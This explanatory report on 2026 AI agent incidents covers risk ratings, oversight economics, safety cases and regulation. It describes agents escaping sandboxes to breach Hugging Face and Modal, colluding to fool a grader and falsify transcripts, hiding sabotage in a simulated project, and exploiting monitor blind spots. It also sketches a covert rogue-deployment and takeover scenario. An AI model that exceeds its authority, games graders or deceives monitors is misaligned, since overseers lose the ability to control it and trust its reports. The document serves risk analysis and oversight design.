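None of these cases came close to a catastrophe. The largest breaches, by OpenAI's escaped agents, affected the cloud company Modal as well as Hugging Face, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). Several further things would have to go wrong for agents to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could make a catastrophe more likely. Several involve agents hiding inside a company or corrupting its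 research. Two other routes, a fault shared by many copies and growing dependence, don't require the model to be hostile.

| Route | What it requires | What people have observed | What nobody has reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue deployment | Agents obtain computers and credentials, start unauthorised copies, hide them and keep them running | Agents gained administrator access at OpenAI and got back online after a repair | Copies that outlast their task or survive a determined effort to remove them |
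| Sabotage of AI research | Agents do much of the research, damage it unnoticed, and the damage carries over into later models | Agents do much of the work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hid sabotage in a simulated project | A released model that an earlier model deliberately corrupted |
| One fault in many copies | Many organisations rely on one model, and a shared trigger causes harm faster than they can recover | Several developers lost data to the same model | Simultaneous failure of essential services |
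| Gradual dependence | Organisations lose the people or systems they would need to stop using agents | Agents take on more work, and users approve more of it automatically | An organisation that found its agents dangerous and could not afford to switch them off |

A rogue deployment is a group of AI agents running without their developer's authorisation or knowledge. Hiding inside the developer's own systems is easier than escaping in one respect, because the model and the expensive chips it needs are already there. In its Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026, METR found that some of the incidents it catalogued approached the severity required to set up a minimal rogue deployment. Keeping one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down appeared well beyond the abilities agents had shown.

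The summer's events strengthened the first finding without clearly overturning the second. OpenAI's agents took control of part of its research infrastructure, but lost their administrator accounts within a day of the alert. Staff then overlooked one version of the models for six days after the supposed shutdown, though nobody was trying to hide it. Of the summer's events, these were the most like the start of a rogue deployment, but METR and Redwood Research couldn't examine them properly because, as Nolan reports, OpenAI limited their review to roughly the week of the Hugging Face breach.

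Training can pass on bad behaviour, and so damage AI research, without any agent plotting sabotage. When the agent broke into the hospital data, the automated grader marked some of its responses correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, explains that if the scoring program doesn't detect the cheating, "it pays out anyway", and the model becomes more likely to cheat next time. If a company's agents also write its training tasks and grade the results, such an error could persist through several generations of models. But cheating is easier to notice as it becomes more common, so it would probably lead to catastrophe only if it stayed rare or hidden until it mattered.

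The easiest route to catastrophe to picture is a fault shared by many copies of an agent, because ordinary software has already produced something like it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of losing their records system for a day. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals fail each year, and nearby hospitals can take their patients. If all 1,000 use the same agent and a single trigger makes every copy fail, the average is still ten failures a year, but they come all at once, on one day per century on average. This would become a catastrophe only if the agents controlled something essential and recovery was slow.

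Gradual dependence makes the other routes worse. In the inequality q(1 − c)L > B, the benefit B includes avoiding any losses from having to manage without the agent. If the shop's developer switches off the invoice agent this month, they lose two hours a night. If the developer leaves and nobody else learns the billing code, switching off the agent in three years might disrupt the shop for months. The shop could then rationally keep an agent that it would have rejected at the start. This route is also the hardest to observe because it happens gradually.

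### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk from misalignment in its own models three times this year.

| Date in 2026 | Main models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

These are ratings of catastrophic risk, so a database deletion would not count. In its February report, Anthropic focused on sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by about half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. It argued that Opus 4.6 resembled earlier models that had caused no such trouble, that tests had found no consistent dangerous goals, and that the model wasn't capable enough to have faked the results. It also thought the model had limited ability to reason without writing anything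 down and to carry out long tasks. In the same report, Anthropic considered serious sabotage "highly plausible" if models did major technical work with very little oversight, depending on their goals and on how closely people monitored them.

In April, Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" but noted the increase. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company moved it to "low" in August because of the cybersecurity incidents. According to the reasoning quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the August document, Anthropic's individual claims still implied a very low risk, but it chose the higher rating "in an abundance of caution" because it had become less certain. The change therefore reflects doubt about Anthropic's own argument more than the discovery of a dangerous goal. Because the ratings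 are words, they don't show whether the risk doubled or rose tenfold.

The two ratings may also cover slightly different things. The February definition included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but Mowshowitz says the August one excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. If so, the estimate rose even though the definition narrowed.

Much of the August argument depends on detection. To do something catastrophic inside Anthropic, a model would probably have to reason about it often and try more than once, so monitors would catch it at least once, and staff would then stop it. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of being detected, a model that made 30 attempts would have a 96% chance of getting caught. But if the monitors have a shared blind spot, 30 attempts are little more likely to be caught than one. Anthropic's offline monitor had a blind spot of this kind when Mythos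 5 kept calling its surroundings a simulation. The argument also requires staff to act on what they find, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June.

Mowshowitz similarly objects that Anthropic seems too confident that it would notice misconduct, since it missed three break-ins among its own evaluation transcripts until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. But he accepts that current models are probably poor at covert action, and thinks "low" is a reasonable rating for now.

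METR (2026), which checked parts of this reasoning from outside, agreed in March that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misalignment was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. An early version of the model had broken into an outsider's computer in January, but nobody knew this until August. The break-in happened in a test, not in public use, and wouldn't have changed METR's conclusion by itself. But it shows that an argument from a clean record can be fragile, because a serious incident can go unnoticed for months.

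METR was more critical of the February report's separate argument about AI that automates research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support its rating of "very low", though the rating could still be right.

Self-assessments can also fail because the company overlooks part of its own operations. Anthropic later found that contractors had held about 133 million conversations with its models while the filters against biological weapons were off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low" because the report had not covered the platforms the contractors used. The lapse concerned weapons rather than misalignment, but Anthropic took the discovery as a sign that it probably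 had other, similar problems it didn't know about.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack was a warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, considers it a major warning and possibly the last clear one. Cotra wrote in August that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases mostly involved single agents that edited a test or found an answer file. In this case, agents that were supposed to be isolated teamed up and divided research on how to fool the grader. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, even when this didn't help their own scores. The agents also worked on ways to falsify their transcripts.

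Cotra expects that within about six months agents will be capable of setting up a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company, and sketches how it could grow. The hidden agents would weaken the systems meant to find them and recruit newer models as the company trained them. The company would meanwhile hand more of its work to the compromised systems, until the agents in effect controlled it. By then governments and armies might depend on those systems too. This scenario combines three of the four routes, and its later steps require people to keep supplying chips to the systems and trusting them for a long time without noticing what is happening.

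OpenAI agrees with at least part of this. It called the incident a "warning shot" and thinks other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon be similarly capable.

The word "feels" suggests that the 50% figure is an impression, and it is hard to say what it is half of. If the remaining steps are more of the same, such as larger teams and longer plans, agents may cover them quickly. But they may include something new. The agents were pursuing a good grade, and nobody has shown that they were trying to keep existing once they had it, or that they were seriously trying to deceive people. Cotra agrees that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. A swarm that disbands after the exam is still a security problem, but it could become a catastrophe if it stayed to protect itself.

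Sceptics can also point out that the worst incidents came from tests in which companies had asked agents to hack, removed the usual safeguards and failed to block internet access. OpenAI's commercial setup seems to make such attacks far less likely. The Claude break-ins looked even narrower in scope. Anthropic stresses that its models never stopped trying to solve the exercise they had been given, that each incident involved a single instance of Claude, and that some of the models tried to stop. On this view, the incidents mainly show careless testing and are very weak evidence about whether a well-guarded agent would ever seek power.

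This argument is good when applied to customers but weaker when applied to AI companies. The routes through rogue deployment and sabotaged research begin inside those companies, which run their most capable models internally, often before anyone has finished testing them. Customers rarely run agents in permissive evaluations, but OpenAI did so as an ordinary part of its work in July. The claim about narrow goals was about Claude, and it doesn't fully apply to OpenAI's agents, since they worked together to attack another company. An agent with a modest goal can still do great damage if the easiest way to achieve it is to attack other people's systems.

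The incidents are therefore strong evidence that capable agents will sometimes go far beyond their authority to finish a task, but weak evidence about whether they would try to keep power afterwards. Later cases could help settle the second question. They would support Cotra's view if agents kept their access after a task ended, or falsified records to deceive investigators instead of a grading program. If serious incidents became rare now that OpenAI has blocked live internet access in training and evaluation, that would support the sceptics. OpenAI took two or three months to discover several of its June cases, so it is too early for a lack of reports from October and November to mean much.

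## How much authority to grant when understanding is incomplete

People have to decide how much authority to give an agent before they know how often it will exceed that authority. They can choose from many levels between full trust and refusal. For each level, they can ask how low the failure rate must be for that level to be worthwhile, and what evidence would show that the rate is low enough.

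### The break-even failure rate

Suppose letting an agent run without step-by-step approval saves $200, and a failure costs $10 million. The run pays off on average only if the chance of failure is below 200/10,000,000, or 1 in 50,000. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 150,000 test runs without a failure, all representative of the real work, to be 95% confident that the chance is that low. At eight hours a run, that is about 137 years of continuous running.

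Even an agent that is safe enough would probably fail this test. If its true failure rate were 1 in 150,000, a third of the maximum allowed, it would still have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 150,000 runs. After one failure, the developer would need about 237,000 runs in total, with no further failures, to be equally confident. If the tests used real access, an agent right at the limit would cause three failures on average, costing $30 million, so the developer has to use a simulation, which may not match the real work.

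Reducing what a failure can cost is usually much cheaper than proving that failures are rare.

| Arrangement | Average cost of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | $10 million | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Full access, but staff reverse 99% of failures at a cost of $1,000 each | About $101,000 | About 1 in 500 | About 1,500 |
| Access limited so that a failure costs at most $20,000 | $20,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 |

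If the developer relies on reversing failures, it also has to show that staff can reverse 99% of them. About 300 successful recovery drills in a row would support this, which is far less work than 150,000 runs. But the drills are misleading if the agent can damage the means of recovery, for example by deleting the backups along with the database.

Recovery is also harder once an action affects another organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that an agent's owner cannot unilaterally reverse a binding deal or recall data the agent has sent elsewhere. The owner needs the other side's cooperation or must go through a legal dispute.

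### Unlimited losses and losses that fall on others

The break-even calculation uses the average loss, and a very rare outcome can dominate that average. If one failure in 1,000 costs $100 billion and the rest cost $10 million each, the average failure costs about $110 million, and the acceptable rate falls to 1 in 550,000. A developer who had seen 50 failures would probably have seen none of the extreme ones, and so would underestimate the average cost by a factor of 11. If nobody can put an upper limit on the loss, this method cannot justify the permission, no matter how many runs are completed without a failure.

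Relying on averages also means assuming that gains from later runs can make up for a loss. That assumption holds for a large company that occasionally pays for a ruined database, but not for a company that the failure would bankrupt, or for a catastrophe that affects everyone.

The owner may not bear the whole loss. A company with $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its break-even rate is 1 in 5,000 even if the failure does $10 million of damage to other people. It could rationally run an agent ten times as likely to fail as the public should accept. Liability insurance would help if insurers could price the risk, but they have the same trouble estimating the failure rate. When many organisations use the same model, each can also calculate its own risk correctly and still leave out the extra harm from all of them failing at once. These are good reasons for someone other than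 the agent's owner to set some of the limits.

### Approving only the consequential actions

Approving every action can take as much time as the agent saves. If an agent makes 500 tool calls and each takes a minute to check, the reviewer will spend more than eight hours on them. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% looked irreversible. At that rate, checking only those calls would take about four minutes per run.

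Reviewing consequential actions before they happen requires a reliable way to recognise them. A harmful sequence of ordinary steps is harder to recognise than a single action such as deleting a database. The reviewer also has to understand the action well enough to know when to refuse it.

Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers come to trust automated outputs too much, and that repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex. They recommend capping how much each reviewer has to check and planting known errors to measure how many the reviewer catches. If requests exceed the cap, the organisation should slow the agents, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. This would make approval more meaningful, but the organisation would lose some of the speed that made the agents attractive.

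People may also lose the skills they need for reviewing. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 8,356 risk scenarios from descriptions of 2,078 job tasks. About a fifth concerned workers losing skills or the ability to oversee agents, mostly in jobs where the agent assisted a person instead of replacing one. Forty-five workers judged a sample of scenarios from their own occupations to be plausible. Because a model generated the scenarios, the proportions are weak evidence of how often these risks occur. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people so that they stay in practice.

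### Widening authority as a record accumulates

An owner can start an agent on small jobs and give it more authority as it completes more runs without a failure. If each run saves $200, the rule of three implies that after n such runs the owner could let the agent risk a loss of about 200n/3 dollars, which is $20,000 after 300 runs and $200,000 after 3,000.

A shop with one run a night would reach only about $24,000 in a year. If its supplier replaced the model every six months and the shop started over each time, it would never get past about $12,000. The shop could also use other customers' records, but their work may differ from its own.

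An agent's record can also lead people to grant it too much authority, as the UK AI Security Institute did with open internet access in its July tests. To widen authority safely, an owner needs evidence from tasks like the new ones, including tasks that are impossible or offer tempting shortcuts. The owner should also be willing to narrow the agent's authority when the model, its tools or its surroundings change.

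### Narrow permissions, a ban, and the cost of refusing

Giving an AI system narrow permissions, with a way to recover from errors, requires the least knowledge of the model but rules out many uses. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups, and found two main patterns. Companies used productivity agents internally, where staff or software could check the output, and gave customer-facing agents tightly defined jobs such as extracting information from documents. It was not yet clear which customer-facing jobs would suit a flexible agent with a lot of autonomy.

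Under a ban on full autonomy, which Mitchell and colleagues favour, people would not need to estimate very small failure rates. But if full autonomy were defined broadly enough to cover the overnight invoice agent, the ban would stop work whose risks the shop can limit in other ways. A ban on agents that people cannot stop, or that may copy themselves to new computers, would be easier to justify because ordinary work rarely needs either feature.

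Refusing autonomy can also do harm. If approving each step added a year to the search for a drug that would save 1,000 lives a year, 1,000 more people would die, unless something else was already delaying the drug. For example, a faster search would save nobody if promising compounds were already waiting for laboratory tests. An agent that searches published data does not need to send emails or spend money, so narrow permissions may preserve nearly all the benefit of autonomy. The fair comparison is between full autonomy and the safest arrangement that would still get the work done.

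An agent that defends against hackers is harder to restrict, because it has to be able to change a live system to repair it. If attackers can exploit a flaw within an hour and an engineer takes eight hours to approve the repair, the system is exposed for at least seven hours. The owner could authorise reversible measures in advance, such as disconnecting a server, and require the engineer's approval only for permanent changes. Anthropic already gives some outside partners models with reduced cyber safeguards for defensive work, and is drawing up conditions for partners who use Mythos 5 this way.

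### A slower frontier

All of these policies concern existing agents. Slower development would give people more time to understand the next ones. *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), an open letter from employees of leading AI companies, warns that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

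Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter's aim as having tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter does not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One version of the letter lists 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 a few days after publication. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

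The case for coordination rests on competition between AI laboratories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be needed, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all held back. To escape it, each company has to be able to check what its rivals are doing. Coordinating a slowdown therefore requires more knowledge about who is training new models, and how quickly, than about any particular agent.

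A slowdown would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI, and the extra time would help only if people used it to improve testing and control. Countries may also struggle to agree on one. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic". If some countries refused to take part, a slowdown could put them in the lead rather than provide extra time for that work.

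A company can still put safety ahead of speed in its own work. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the summer's incidents. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its product teams had also paused most new features. The company also supports a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing the whole industry. One signatory, John Schulman, wants laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

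### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written safety cases. They start with one main claim, divide it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and give evidence for each.

For the invoice agent, the main claim might be that no nightly run will cost the shop more than $20,000. It could depend on three smaller claims:

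- The agent can't reach the customer database or send email. The evidence would be the computer's configuration and the failure of deliberate attempts to break out.
- The developer catches serious billing errors before they reach customers. The evidence would be the share of planted errors that the developer finds.
- The shop can restore its code and records within a day. The evidence would be regular recovery drills.

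Dividing the argument this way shows where it is weak. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of these claims, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all three are true is only about 86%. Backup protections strengthen the argument, because all of them must fail before the harm occurs. An assessor therefore needs to know which claims must all hold and which protections back each other up.

Safety cases can give false confidence when people write them to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case contained serious errors. He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years. People could make the same assumption about an AI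 agent with a clean record.

A good safety case for an agent would also state when it expires. The assessor should re-examine the evidence whenever the agent gets a new model or tool, or an unexpected route out of the sandbox turns up. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through a package store that was supposed to be their only outside connection, so a safety case that treated their isolation as certain would have been wrong from the start.

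### Agents whose activities nobody can list

Conventional risk assessment requires a full list of what a system will do. Reid and colleagues explain that a general-purpose agent makes this impossible, because people use it for work they haven't specified in advance. Its behaviour can also differ between runs. As a result, many agents never get past the experimental stage, because assessors won't authorise behaviour they can't describe or guarantee.

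Assessors have good reason not to sign off an unlimited set of activities, since doing so would make the assessment meaningless. The usual solution is to restrict the agent enough for a traditional assessment to cover it. A safety case can make this easier by listing what the agent cannot do instead of everything it might do. But an agent with a web browser and a payment card can do so many things that even its limits are hard to describe.

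Reid and colleagues suggest that assessors could approve an agent's plans instead of the agent itself. A plan covers only part of what an agent could do, so an assessor is more likely to understand it. But approval does little good unless something makes the agent follow the plan. Reid and colleagues describe one safeguard for private data in which a planning agent writes a script and separate software runs it, blocking transfers to forbidden destinations. A reviewer could read such a script before it runs. This arrangement is less flexible, because a fixed script can't switch to a new approach when a password expires, and every change would need another approval.

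Reid and colleagues also raise the possibility of treating an agent more like an apprentice, with evidence building up over time. This is the same idea as widening an agent's authority as its record grows, and it has the same problem with new models. They acknowledge that nobody can hold an agent answerable the way an employer can hold an apprentice answerable, so a person still has to accept responsibility.

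### What laws and commitments require people to know

The European Union's AI Act sets the most explicit standard for understanding an AI system in use. *Article 14* requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, spot unexpected behaviour, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much, override its decisions and stop it safely.

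The European Commission's *Article 26* text also requires any organisation that uses these systems to give oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act. If the organisation has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use of the system and notify the supplier and the authorities.

These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for many high-risk uses, including employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties on users begin on 2 August 2028, according to an online guide to *Article 26*. An agent that only fixes invoice code would probably not count as high-risk.

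Once the duties apply, authorities may struggle to enforce them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but will find it much harder to establish whether the overseer will know when to press it.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a transparency report before releasing a new one, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The largest developers, with annual revenue of at least $500 million, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, these largest developers must also send the state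 a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are useful because several of the year's worst incidents began inside AI companies.

The law's incident rules cover much less. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that developers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a California Assembly analysis of the bill defines a reportable loss of control as one "causing death or bodily injury". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law therefore didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Companies must send their reports to the state but don't have to make them public.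 The 15 days also start only when the company discovers an incident, so a company can avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

California is moving towards stricter rules:

- In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. This would oblige developers to look for incidents as well as report them. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost could protect established companies from smaller rivals, though he also thought such protections might be necessary.
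- In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.
- Newsom also signed a law creating a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, as Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks* reports.
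- In November the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

The state's attorney general is also investigating the OpenAI hack, according to Mission Local.

Company commitments are more specific in places. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow certain practices. Before an evaluation, testers should confirm that the sandbox is sealed, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and check that the task has a solution. They should write limits as instructions, for example by telling the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. During the run, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stop the run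 if the model goes out of bounds. These practices address what went wrong in July fairly directly, but they don't apply to ordinary customers using models with safeguards.

| Rule or commitment | Status | What people must know beforehand | What they must find out during or after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Begin in December 2027 or August 2028 | The system's relevant capacities and limits | Unexpected behaviour, and when to override or stop the system |
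| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | How the developer assesses catastrophic risks | Incidents that meet the law's narrow definition |
| Anthropic's practices for outside testers | In use since August 2026 | Whether the sandbox is sealed and the task has a solution | Whether the model goes outside its permitted scope |
| OpenAI's disclosure framework | Voluntary, since September 2026 | Nothing about a particular agent | Misaligned behaviour that the company should publish |

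None of these requires anyone to explain why a model acts as it does. They mostly require people to know its limits and notice trouble, which is more achievable. But companies can withdraw voluntary commitments. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain danger thresholds.

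Learning from an incident also depends on which records are kept. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and users keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and make them available to investigators. Public incident databases usually lack sensitive details such as an agent's chain of thought, which investigators may need to work out why it acted. The EU's rules will require organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so an organisation that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the evidence before anyone knew of the break-in.
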